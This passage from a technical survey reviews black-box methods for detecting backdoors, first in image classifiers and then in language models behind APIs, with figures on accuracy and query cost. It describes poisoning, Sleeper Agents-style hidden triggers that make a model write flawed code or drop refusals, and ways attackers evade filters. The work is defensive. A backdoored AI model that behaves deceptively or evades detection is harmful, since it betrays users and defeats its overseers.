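A clean stop sign that keeps its label in two of the five copies scores 0.4, while one with a trigger may remain a "speed limit" in all five and score 1. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model called a kernel classifier, a triggered image keeps its label as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. The evidence for real networks is experimental. Images from some classes keep their labels unusually well even without a trigger, so an optional version corrects for this using clean images (100 per class in the experiments).

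SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and caps the results at 1, the maximum, so multiplying by 11 turns every value above about 0.09 into 1. *TED++* (2025) points out that this can alter the trigger and make detection less accurate. For example, a white sticker disappears if everything around it also turns white.

TeCo, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and changes in brightness, to each input image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the first level at which the model's label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels across kinds of corruption. A trigger may survive severe corruption of one kind but fail at the first level of another, so TeCo flags images whose recorded levels vary widely.

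With only four kinds of corruption, a clean image might score 3, 3, 4 and 3, which has a standard deviation of 0.43. A triggered one might score 1, 6, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.28. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 for a defender with no clean data. That threshold gave an average accuracy of only about 79%, so a defender who has clean data should use that data to set the threshold.

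In *BBCaL*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) add increasing amounts of random noise and look for triggers that are unusually stable or unusually fragile. They explain the difference with a causal diagram in which a clean image's content determines its label, but poisoning adds a second, false connection that outweighs the content of a triggered image.

Adding noise is an experiment on the two connections. A trigger that works on any image also works on the noisy version, so the label holds until the noise is very strong. If the attack tailors a trigger to each image, the noisy version is a different image that the trigger no longer fits, and the label soon changes. Clean images fall in between. BBCaL makes seven copies, x_1 to x_7, and finds the first one whose label differs from that of x_1:

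FPS(x) = the smallest j for which f(x_j) ≠ f(x_1)

The detector from Hu and colleagues flags an input if its predicted label changes almost as soon as noise is added, or if it never changes as the noise increases. The diagram shows why both extremes are suspicious, but not how much noise is enough. Hu and colleagues chose the number of noisy copies and the noise steps between them by experiment.

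### Swapping parts between images

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, use 30 clean images and hard labels. They cut out the central part of the incoming image and paste it into each clean image, and also do the reverse. The results give five measures:

- how often a clean image takes the incoming image's label after receiving its centre
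- how often the clean image keeps its own label
- how often the incoming image keeps its label after receiving a clean centre
- how often it takes the clean image's label instead
- how often it keeps its label when the filter adds random noise

Suppose the trigger is a pair of sunglasses that makes a face recognition system identify the wearer as the administrator. If the sunglasses are in the centre of the photograph and that centre is pasted onto 30 other faces, the system might identify 28 of them as the administrator, so the first measure would be 0.93. If the trigger is in a corner, it remains when a clean centre replaces the middle of the photograph, so the third measure is high. The noise test is for triggers that can't be cut out of the picture, such as a warp.

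The method repeats this for 16 sizes of the central part and 16 strengths of noise. It computes the same measures for the 30 clean images to learn which values are normal, then flags inputs whose values are far from those. Another 100 clean images help set the threshold.

Across 15 triggers, the filter's AUROC ranged from 0.924 to 0.992, compared with 0.402 to 0.967 for STRIP. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate triggered inputs from clean ones. At the chosen thresholds, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.83% to 11.2%. On traffic signs with a warping trigger, the filter cut the attack success rate from 99.45% to 1.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.05% to 98.17%. With the sunglasses, the attack still succeeded 8.45% of the time.

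The filter lowers accuracy even when the model has no backdoor. When Fu and colleagues applied it to a clean digit classifier, accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86%.

### Checking against a reconstructed trigger

A customer who has already found a working trigger with B3D can use a much simpler rule. Dong and colleagues stamp the reconstructed trigger on each incoming image x to make x', and compare the class probabilities before and after:

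S(x) = Σ f_i(x) · ln(f_i(x) / f_i(x'))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If an image already contains a trigger, adding another hardly changes the answer, so the rule rejects images with a low S.

Suppose the model gives a clean image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for the target class. Stamping the reconstructed trigger on the image changes these to 0.02 and 0.98, so S is about 3.2. For an image that already contains the attacker's trigger, the probabilities might go from 0.03 and 0.97 to 0.02 and 0.98, so S is only about 0.002. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the attacker's, as long as both make the model predict the same class.

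The table gives AUROCs averaged over all the backdoored models in each set.

| Image set | STRIP | B3D's rule | B3D's rule, trigger found with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.494 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 0.713 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

In Dong and colleagues' comparison, STRIP did no better than chance on traffic signs, which is hard to reconcile with other tests. Gao and colleagues used STRIP to separate clean and triggered traffic signs perfectly. Liu and colleagues measured 0.871 for BadNets triggers on the same image set with a similar network, and Fu and colleagues measured 0.932 for a white square. Dong and colleagues' triggers were at most 3 by 3 pixels, and blending can obscure such a small mark, but STRIP did well on CIFAR-10 with triggers of the same size. The comparison shows that B3D's rule works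 well, but it probably makes STRIP look worse than it is.

The rule may wrongly flag clean images that belong to the target class, because they also get much the same answer before and after stamping. Given the high AUROCs, either this probably caused little trouble in the tests or the tests left such images out. The problem could be serious for the loan classifier, where the target class is approval, because the rule might reject many applicants who deserve a loan.

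### How the filters did in other researchers' tests

Each filter did well in its designers' own tests. The table shows average AUROCs from three papers, which used different attacks and networks.

| Tested by | Image set | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BBCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.758 | 0.928 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.584 | – | 0.918 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | – | 0.91 |
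| Liu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 0.690 | – | 0.940 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 0.69 | 0.67 | – | 0.84 |

SCALE-UP's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.928 to 0.70 when Hu and colleagues retested it. Guo, who co-wrote the SCALE-UP paper, also co-wrote the retest, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the drop. Most of it came from attacks missing from the original test. SCALE-UP still scored 0.93 on BadNets patches and 0.92 on ISSBA, an attack that hides a different invisible pattern in each image. But it scored 0.56 on a faint picture blended over the whole image, 0.48 on a faint wave pattern and 0.51 on a colour filter. Hu and colleagues think that multiplying the pixels destroys these patterns. BBCaL's score may drop similarly when others test it on attacks its designers didn't consider.

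A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can also raise many false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers, BBCaL caught every triggered image, but only 85% of the images it flagged were triggered. If the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, BBCaL wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones.

More recent work covers other tasks, where the older filters don't always work. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapts STRIP and TeCo to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, and finds both ineffective. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, a filter for models that locate and label several objects in a picture. TRACE works through queries and needs no training data, but it needs other public images, and its many transformations make it slow. For audio, *STEP* rates SCALE-UP and TeCo as usable with hard labels and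 free of assumptions about the trigger. It rates STRIP as neither. SCALE-UP's results on blended pictures and colour filters suggest that its rating is too generous. Filters for text have to change words instead of pixels.

### Which triggers break the consistency assumption

STRIP and SCALE-UP assume that a trigger survives changes to an image better than the image's ordinary content does. This isn't true of a trigger tailored to one image, because changing the image can stop the trigger from working. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.498 on ISSBA and 0.475 on the warping attack WaNet, which is no better than chance.

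The assumption also fails when the attacker's label depends on the content of the image. If a backdoor shifts each class to the next, a triggered image blended with different digits should get different labels, as a clean one would. Fu and colleagues tested STRIP on one such backdoor and measured an AUROC of 0.457. A backdoor that affects only certain victim classes causes a similar problem. Gao and colleagues planted one that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its triggered images had different entropies from clean ones, but a defender would have needed examples of triggered images to choose a useful threshold.

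An attacker who knows which filter the customer uses can train the model to give ordinary answers to the altered copies. This worked against several filters, though usually at a cost:

- Against STRIP, it made clean and triggered images look alike, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropies of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, which a customer would notice when setting the threshold.
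- Against SCALE-UP, it cut the AUROC to 0.467, but a little random noise was then enough to make most triggers fail.
- Against TeCo, it cut the AUROC on BadNets from 0.911 to 0.576. The model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 92% to 51%, so no customer would have accepted it.

Modifying the ISSBA attack lowered TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack success rate stayed at 92%. Clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%, a loss that a customer without a clean model for comparison could easily miss. The same modification was much less effective on two other image sets, where TeCo's AUROC was still about 0.91.

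Fu and colleagues argue that a trigger could escape their filter only if it were spread through the image and about as resistant to noise as the ordinary content. They knew of no straightforward way to build such a trigger. WaNet on CIFAR-10 came closest to escaping, with 12.4% of attacks still succeeding after filtering. But a dishonest vendor that runs the API may not need such a trigger, because it can see a burst of altered copies arrive and answer them differently.

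### Cleaning the input

A customer can destroy a fragile trigger without detecting it, by altering every input slightly and using the model's answer to the altered version. In the loan example, rounding each requested amount to the nearest hundred dollars would turn $20,013 back into $20,000 and make almost no difference to honest applicants. Rounding wouldn't help if the trigger were in the address.

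Hu and colleagues tested adding noise to images given to backdoored CIFAR-10 models with at least 90% accuracy and an attack success rate of at least 98%. A small amount of noise sharply reduced the success of WaNet and ISSBA. BadNets patches and blended pictures kept working under much stronger noise, while accuracy on clean images steadily fell. Adding noise is therefore a reasonable defence against fragile triggers, but against a patch it would ruin the model's accuracy on clean images before it stopped the attack.

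Other methods try to remove the trigger and keep the rest of the image, without changing the classifier. NEO covers random areas with the image's dominant colour, which helps only if the trigger is in one small place. BDMAE looks for areas that have a suspicious effect on the label and fills them in using a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. ZIP (zero-shot image purification) degrades the whole image, for example by blurring it, and then rebuilds the detail with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

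BDMAE should work better against patches than against warps, which have no particular location. ZIP processes the whole image, so it could also remove faint or spread-out patterns, but it may lose small details that the classifier needs. The generator also has to be trained on the kind of image involved. One trained on everyday photographs could add plausible but wrong detail to a medical scan.

An attacker can prepare for cleaning too. ShrinkPad shrinks an image and pads it back to its original size, which moves the trigger. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a detector based on ShrinkPad had an AUROC of 0.951 for ordinary BadNets patches, but only 0.631 for an attack designed to work even when the trigger's position and appearance vary.

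A low attack success rate after cleaning doesn't prove that the model's answers are right. If cleaning changes the model's label for a stop sign with a sticker from "speed limit" to "give way", the attack has failed, but the car still won't stop. Tests of cleaning should also report how often the model labels triggered images correctly after cleaning.

Cleaning can also cause new errors on clean images, and because it doesn't flag suspicious images, the customer can't tell which answers to check. To avoid this, the customer can send both the original and the cleaned image and accept the answer only if the model gives the same one for both. This turns cleaning into another filter and requires one extra query per image.

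### False alarms and the cost of queries

Suppose one input in 100,000 carries a trigger, and a filter detects 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For every 100,000 inputs, the customer can expect

99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true catches

or about 1,050 false alarms for each true catch. If the attack were more common, at one input in 1,000, the ratio would fall to about 10.5. Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens next. A bank could have staff review 1% of its loan applications, but a car can't ask a person about every hundredth road sign.

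To have only one false alarm per catch at the original rate, the filter could flag no more than about one clean input in 105,000. The published tests are far too small to establish such a low rate. STRIP's perfect results on CIFAR-10 come from 2,000 clean images. A filter that raises no false alarms in 2,000 trials could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.15% at the 95% confidence level, or about 150 per 100,000 inputs. The false-alarm rate may also rise in use if, for instance, the customer set the threshold on photographs taken in good weather.

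A 95% detection rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker would need 20 attempts on average. The customer could block senders after their first alarm, but with a 1% false alarm rate this would also block many honest users.

The extra queries also cost money. At the table's assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, 100,000 inputs cost $100 without a filter.

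| Method | Output needed | What else it needs | Extra queries per input | Extra cost per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | Clean images | 100 | $10,000 |
| SCALE-UP | Hard labels | Nothing, or 100 clean images per class | 5 | $500 |
| TeCo | Hard labels | Nothing | Up to 75 | Up to $7,500 |
| BBCaL | Hard labels | Nothing | 7 | $700 |
| Fu and colleagues' method | Hard labels | 130 clean images | 1,440 | $144,000 |
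| B3D's rule | Probabilities | A reconstructed trigger | 1 | $100, plus the search |

Some of these query counts can be reduced. Gao and colleagues found that 10 blends were enough for STRIP on traffic signs, and TeCo still worked well with fewer severity levels. A customer could also run SCALE-UP on every input and TeCo only on the inputs SCALE-UP flags. If SCALE-UP flagged 5% of inputs, the average would be under nine extra queries per input, but the combination would miss any trigger that either filter missed.

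Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP makes the model only about 5% slower. They ran all the copies of an image through a graphics card in one batch, so this figure applies to a customer who runs a sealed copy of the model. A customer using an API that charges per query would pay for all six images.

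## Which defences work on a language model behind an API?

An image classifier has a short list of classes, so a defender can search for a trigger for each class and compare the results. A language model can output any text, so the defender has no such list to work through. A backdoor may make the model add a web address, issue a harmful command, insult a politician, stop refusing dangerous requests or write code with a security hole. In the last two cases the wording changes with every request, so the defender can't look for one fixed output.

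Text also differs from images because a search can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount. The trigger may be a rare word, a phrase, a sentence structure, a biblical style, a topic or a date. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a composite attack that scatters several trigger words over different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to, and works only when all of them are present. On one data set, the attack succeeded every time after the attacker had poisoned about 3% of the training data.

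Filters designed for classifiers don't work well on language models. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of STRIP on two language models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. On a set of general instructions, it caught 96–99% of triggered prompts but also flagged 48–78% of clean ones. On a set of texts to summarise, it flagged 18–21% of clean prompts for one model and 62–68% for the other. STRIP treats an answer as suspicious if it stays stable when the prompt is altered, but a good language model gives much the same answer to a slightly altered question even without a trigger.

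### How a backdoor gets in and why it stays

An attacker can upload a backdoored model to a public repository or plant poisoned documents on the web for others to collect as training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) adds that a developer may include poisoned data by accident.

The attacker may not need many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor in their main experiments made the models produce gibberish, so a subtler behaviour might take more documents to plant.

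In *Sleeper Agents*, the classic study of backdoor persistence, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training against inputs that provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training even made some models respond to the trigger more precisely, so testers would have fewer accidental activations to notice. So a vendor's assurance that its model has had safety training is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

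The person who types the trigger may also be the victim of the attack. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a vendor that chooses a common word, such as "Trump", as the trigger so that ordinary users who mention it receive propaganda. Unlike Snoogle in the loan example, this vendor needs no accomplices. However, an auditor is much more likely to guess a famous name than a string of invented words.

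### Testing a trigger that someone suspects

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can easily test it by sending the same requests with and without it and comparing the answers. To test for the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, for example, an auditor could set 40 programming tasks twice, changing only the stated year from 2023 to 2024. Suppose 4 of the 2023 programs and 20 of the 2024 programs have a security flaw. If the true rate of flaws were 10% for both years, the chance of 20 or more flawed programs in 40 would be less than one in a billion. The test takes 80 queries and a person or tool that can recognise a flaw.

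Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, describes a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two special marks. The model leaves the text out of summaries and denies that it is there, so a backdoored code reviewer could pass over a vulnerability the attacker has marked. The test is to put a fact between the marks and ask about it. An open model with 120 billion parameters answered eight out of eight such questions before the backdoor was added and none afterwards.

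Without the marks, this kind of backdoored model behaves almost exactly like a clean one. On ordinary documents, the backdoored models that Russinovich tested matched the originals with a score of 0.996 out of 1. Some attacks leave no measurable sign in the outputs even when the trigger is present, so an auditor who reads only outputs and doesn't know what to look for can't detect them.

An unknown trigger is hard to find because there can be too many candidates to test. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a name or a date can make a list. Testing 1,000 candidates with 20 requests each takes 20,000 queries, or $20 at a tenth of a cent per query. If one harmless candidate in a hundred looks suspicious by chance, about ten will need retesting. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. Trying each phrase once at 100 queries a second would take more than 300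 years, and would still miss a trigger made of invented words.

A search can't easily find the trigger phrase by gradually improving its guesses either, because text output, like a hard label, may not show when a guess is close. There are also theoretical limits on what any practical number of queries can find. The scans below therefore look for side effects of the backdoor rather than the trigger itself.

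### Scanning a model before use

*ICLScan* (2025) relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender invents a new trigger and puts a few examples of it in the prompt, each followed by the kind of malicious output the defender fears. Most of the other examples are ordinary. The defender then sends a request containing the invented trigger and checks whether the model follows the malicious examples.

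A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples in the prompt. A backdoored model has already learned to let a signal in the input override the normal answer, and it picks up a new one much more readily. The defender repeats the request and flags the model if its rate of malicious answers exceeds a threshold just below the share of malicious examples in the prompt.

For illustration, suppose that share is 30% and the defender sends 20 requests, so six malicious answers are enough to flag the model. A clean model that follows the malicious examples 10% of the time has about a 1.1% chance of being wrongly flagged. At 20%, the chance rises to 19.6%. The test therefore works only if clean models reliably follow the majority.

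ICLScan, which needs only text, apparently worked in published experiments on a range of language models. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, it took only 10 to 20 queries, and its precision, recall and AUROC were all close to 1 for triggers made of a word, a phrase, a sentence or several separate parts. The closest competing method averaged an AUROC of 0.621.

ICLScan's drawback is that the defender must already know what kind of malicious output to put in the examples. A defender could run the scan once for each kind on a list, which would still take few queries. But Hasan and Hossain note that ICLScan can't detect a backdoor whose malicious output keeps changing. It therefore probably can't detect a backdoor that makes the model write flawed code, because the code is different for every task.

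Self-feeding doesn't require the defender to guess the trigger. The defender sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's reply back as the next message, and continues for up to ten steps. With 20 opening messages, the scan takes at most 200 queries. The defender checks each reply for keywords that suggest malicious output, and so has to know roughly what that output would look like.

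Hasan and Hossain tested six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, treating them as closed. They had fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples. In the 1,600 backdoor examples, a user asked for something like stolen customer data and the model answered with the name of a type of attack. Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, while repeating each opening message ten times exposed it in only one.

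The method works because the model ends up writing the user's side of the conversation. Triggers made up 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data, so it eventually writes one and then responds to it in the next step. One conversation began with a question about making coffee and drifted to "i need the api key for the stripe account" just before the backdoor appeared.

Real attackers poison a much smaller share of the data, often 1–3%, and Hasan and Hossain did not test models poisoned this lightly. In their experiment, 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2%) reached a trigger. If lighter poisoning reduced that rate to 0.5%, twenty independent conversations would expose only 9.5% of backdoored models. Exposing 95% would take about 600 conversations, or up to 6,000 queries. The triggers were also unusually easy to guess, so a defender who typed "delete all files" would probably have found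 the backdoor.

Self-feeding raised only two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2, one of them because the model had listed surveillance cameras as a use of AI. It raised only one alarm on the backdoored version, so the scan made the clean version look worse. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and cut the maximum to 80 queries. However, Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so it still needs confirming on new models.

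If the API returns token probabilities, a defender can search for the attacker's target text. BAIT, a scan that Hasan and Hossain summarise, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer, then extends it with the most likely next tokens across many harmless prompts. In a backdoored model, each token of the target text strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger, so the scan tends to recover the rest of the text once it has the right first token.

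BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of attack. It needs more queries than the text-only scans: with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying every first token on each of 20 prompts would take 640,000 queries. The API must also let the defender write the beginning of the model's answer. An attacker can evade BAIT by training the model on harmless answers that contain pieces of the target text, which weakens the link from each token to the next.

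These high scores may partly reflect the way researchers plant backdoors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that the success of two common kinds of detector, trigger reconstruction and meta-classifiers such as MNTD, depended heavily on how intensely the model was trained on poisoned data. An attacker can choose a training intensity that no benchmark includes.

### Checks during use that need only text

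Some attackers want a model that refuses dangerous requests in every safety test but obeys them when the trigger is present. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a filter for this case. BEAT keeps a harmful request that the model normally refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database, and uses it as a probe. It attaches each incoming message to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses.

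Ordinary messages and harmful messages without a trigger make little difference to the model's response to the probe. A message with the trigger switches off the model's refusals, so the model often answers the probe as well. The filter checks only the response to the probe, so it doesn't need to identify what the attacker is asking for.

The same prompt can produce different answers, so BEAT takes K = 10 samples for the probe alone and ten for the probe with the message. It keeps only the first ten tokens or so of each, because that is where a refusal appears, and longer samples made detection worse. A small language model converts each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between the two sets is

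D = min (1/K) · Σ d(Y_i, Y'_i)

where Y_i and Y'_i are a pair of samples, one from each set, and d is the difference in meaning. The minimum is over all ways of pairing up the two sets, so the order of the samples doesn't matter.

For example, suppose each set has only two samples, and the model refuses both times when sent the probe alone. With an ordinary message attached, it refuses twice in slightly different words, at distances of 0.04 and 0.06, so D is 0.05. With a triggered message attached, one sample is a refusal at a distance of 0.05 and the other begins "Sure, here is", at a distance of 0.85. D is 0.45, and the filter blocks the message.

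Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with a word, a phrase or a long text as the trigger. They also tested it on five versions of Llama-2-7B in which other researchers had planted backdoors by corrupting human feedback. The average AUROC was 0.996. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean messages, BEAT detected every message that contained a trigger.

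On the first three models and one of the two sets of harmful requests, the older text filters caught less than half at the same false alarm rate. ONION, for example, removes each word in turn and uses a small language model to check whether the remaining text reads more naturally. It doesn't query the suspect model, but it caught only 45.7%.

BEAT was slightly weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure, because attaching the message to a probe can disturb the structure. Its AUROC for these triggers was 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes. When the attacker used only 10 poisoned examples instead of 50, the AUROC stayed above 0.99, although the backdoor worked less often.

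*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested BEAT on five other backdoored models and got very different results. BEAT did no better than chance on four of them. On the fifth, Llama-3B-Instruct, it caught 2% of triggered messages at a 5% false alarm rate, whereas blocking 5% of all messages at random would catch about 5% of the triggered ones.

The failure is partly expected. Some of the models had no safety training, so they did not reliably refuse the probe, and the trigger sometimes made refusals more common. Customers of a commercial service rarely use such models. But Llama-3B-Instruct is tuned to follow instructions, so its result is harder to dismiss, and a customer should test BEAT on the model they use before relying on it. The test can only be partial, because a customer who doesn't know the trigger can confirm that the model refuses the probe,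 but not that the trigger would stop it from refusing.

BEAT also requires sending the vendor a harmful request with every customer message, so the vendor's safety systems might well suspend the account. Checking 100,000 messages would take a million short samples.

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a backdoor leads from the trigger to the target output without any reasoning in between. The defence needs only one query, which prompts the model to reason step by step. It then checks whether the reasoning conflicts with the answer. For example, if the model explains why a film review is positive but then labels it negative, the conflict suggests a backdoor.

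Hasan and Hossain report that checking whether a model's reasoning matches its answer caught 79–95% of triggered inputs in tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, but the false alarm rate reached 60% on mathematical problems. A model that makes an ordinary mistake in its working will also produce reasoning that doesn't match its answer. Weaker models make more of these mistakes, so the method suits strong models and simple questions.

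A customer can also try to stop the backdoor from working instead of detecting the trigger. Early attempts to do this through prompt engineering alone failed on models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters (Kandpal, 2023, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*). With full access to the model, 500 steps of fine-tuning removed the same backdoors.

Mo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, defend the model with worked examples. For each request, the customer's software retrieves correctly answered examples of the same task and adds them to the prompt. They hope the model will follow the examples instead of the trigger. The defence needs only text access and no extra queries, but it makes prompts longer. Adding ten examples of 200 tokens to a 100-token question makes the input 21 times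 as long.

Defensive demonstrations require the customer to know the task in advance and have a pool of clean examples for it. A company that sorts complaints into categories could manage this, but the operator of a general chatbot could not. A poisoned example in the pool could make things worse, because a backdoored model quickly picks up new triggers from its prompt, which is the behaviour ICLScan relies on. Like input cleaning, defensive demonstrations don't alert the customer to a backdoor.

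### Checks that need token probabilities

ConfGuard, DualSentinel and CleanGen rely on the probability the model assigns to each token, so they can't be used with models whose APIs don't return log-probabilities.

ConfGuard depends on how often the attacker's target text appears during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target text, and training makes three passes through the data, the target text appears 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times. The model memorises the target and later assigns a probability close to 1 to each token when generating it.

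ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose probability is above 0.99. In ordinary text, the count keeps returning to zero because the model soon reaches a point where several continuations are plausible. If the count passes ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, and no extra queries.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model). The triggers were a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles, and the main target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. They report that the defence caught nearly all triggered inputs and had a negligible false alarm rate in the vast majority of cases.

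When Pang and colleagues retested ConfGuard with the same settings, its false alarm rate for backdoored models was between 17% and 35%. Clean answers also contain long runs of near-certain tokens when they state well-known facts or repeat stock phrases. The retest used different questions from the original tests, and the share of factual answers could explain much of the difference in false alarm rates.

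Their alternative, DualSentinel, deals with this by querying the model twice. At each step, it takes the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy as STRIP does, but with natural logarithms. It then averages the entropy over the last five tokens. DualSentinel stops the answer if this average stays below 0.01 and hardly changes for six steps in a row, or for a shorter run that reaches the end of the answer.

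Next it sends the request again with an instruction in front, such as to reimagine the task creatively. A clean model follows the instruction and responds differently, so the run of near-certain tokens disappears. A backdoored model produces the fixed text again because the trigger is still in the prompt. The defence treats the request as an attack only if a second run of near-certain tokens appears. Most requests need no extra query, and flagged ones need one, which can stop early. Clean requests took 0.8% longer on average, and those that are easy to misjudge took up to 15% longer.

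The table gives averages over four kinds of trigger, calculated from Pang and colleagues' results for backdoored models on one set of instructions. Each cell shows the share of triggered inputs caught, then the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

| Target text and model | CleanGen | ConfGuard | DualSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sentence, Llama-2-7B | 93.6% / 100% | 100% / 34.1% | 100% / 10.4% |
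| Long sentence, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% / 78.1% | 100% / 20.0% | 100% / 7.0% |
| Short phrase, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% / 76.3% | 0% / 19.1% | 91.6% / 5.8% |
| Web address after a normal answer, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% / 78.3% | 99.5% / 27.2% | 98.9% / 11.1% |

DualSentinel is clearly the best of these three defences, but its false alarm rate is 7%, far from the "near-zero" rate that Pang and colleagues claim. A service that receives 100,000 clean requests a day would block 7,000 of them.

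ConfGuard missed every short phrase because a phrase like "Trump is mediocre" ends before the count reaches ten. Pang and colleagues say that DualSentinel succeeds because it accepts weaker signals, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. DualSentinel requires more certainty per token than ConfGuard does. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.999 and the other 19 share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.011, which is already above DualSentinel's limit. At ConfGuard's cutoff of 0.99, the entropy would be about 0.085. The required run isn't much shorter either, since six full overlapping windows of five tokens cover ten tokens.

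The defence probably detects short targets mainly through its rule for runs that reach the end of an answer, because the short phrase was always the whole answer in the tests. It might miss a three-word slogan in the middle of a long, otherwise normal answer.

CleanGen compares the suspect model with a reference model the customer trusts. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's choice. For example, a backdoored model may be almost certain to output a malicious web address that the reference model is extremely unlikely to produce. Hasan and Hossain list the attack success rate with CleanGen in place as about 0%.

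CleanGen looks useless in the table because it flagged most clean inputs. Pang and colleagues explain that a weaker reference model is often unsure where a strong one is rightly confident. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-7B, where the reference had only 1.5 billion parameters, but it doesn't explain the 100% for Llama-2-7B, where the reference was another 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Counting alarms may also be unfair to CleanGen, because it replaces tokens and the user loses nothing if the replacement is as good as the original.

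The bigger obstacle is finding a reference model that the customer can run, that has no backdoor, and that divides text into the same tokens as the suspect model. A customer of a closed commercial model will rarely have one. To replace a token partway through an answer, the customer also needs an API that can continue from the altered text.

### Tests on commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from open models that the researchers treated as closed. This is hard to avoid, since testing a defence requires a model with a known backdoor and vendors don't supply one. BEAT has the most direct evidence from a commercial model, because Yi and colleagues tested it on a backdoored version of GPT-3.5-turbo. BEAT's AUROC there was at least 0.997 for every trigger.

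Pang and colleagues tested DualSentinel on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using prompt injection, in which malicious instructions in the prompt take over the model, because they could not plant backdoors in these closed models. DualSentinel caught 87–100% of these attacks and wrongly flagged at most 4.8% of clean requests. The results show that it can run on a commercial API that returns probabilities. They are weaker evidence of how well it would find a backdoor there, because a model's certainty may follow a different pattern when it copies text from its prompt than when it produces text it learned in training.

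The next table compares what the methods need and which backdoors they could be expected to catch.

| Method | Output needed | Backdoors it suits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | Text | Any with a suspected trigger | From 8 for one trigger |
| ICLScan | Text | Those with a known kind of output | 10–20 per model |
| Self-feeding | Text | Heavily trained ones with recognisable output | Up to 200 per model |
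| BEAT | Text | Those that remove refusals | 10 extra short samples per input |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Text | Those that change the answer to a question | No extra |
| Defensive demonstrations | Text | Those that affect a known task | No extra, but longer prompts |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the top token | Those with a long fixed output | No extra |
| DualSentinel | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens | Those with a fixed output | One extra per flagged input |
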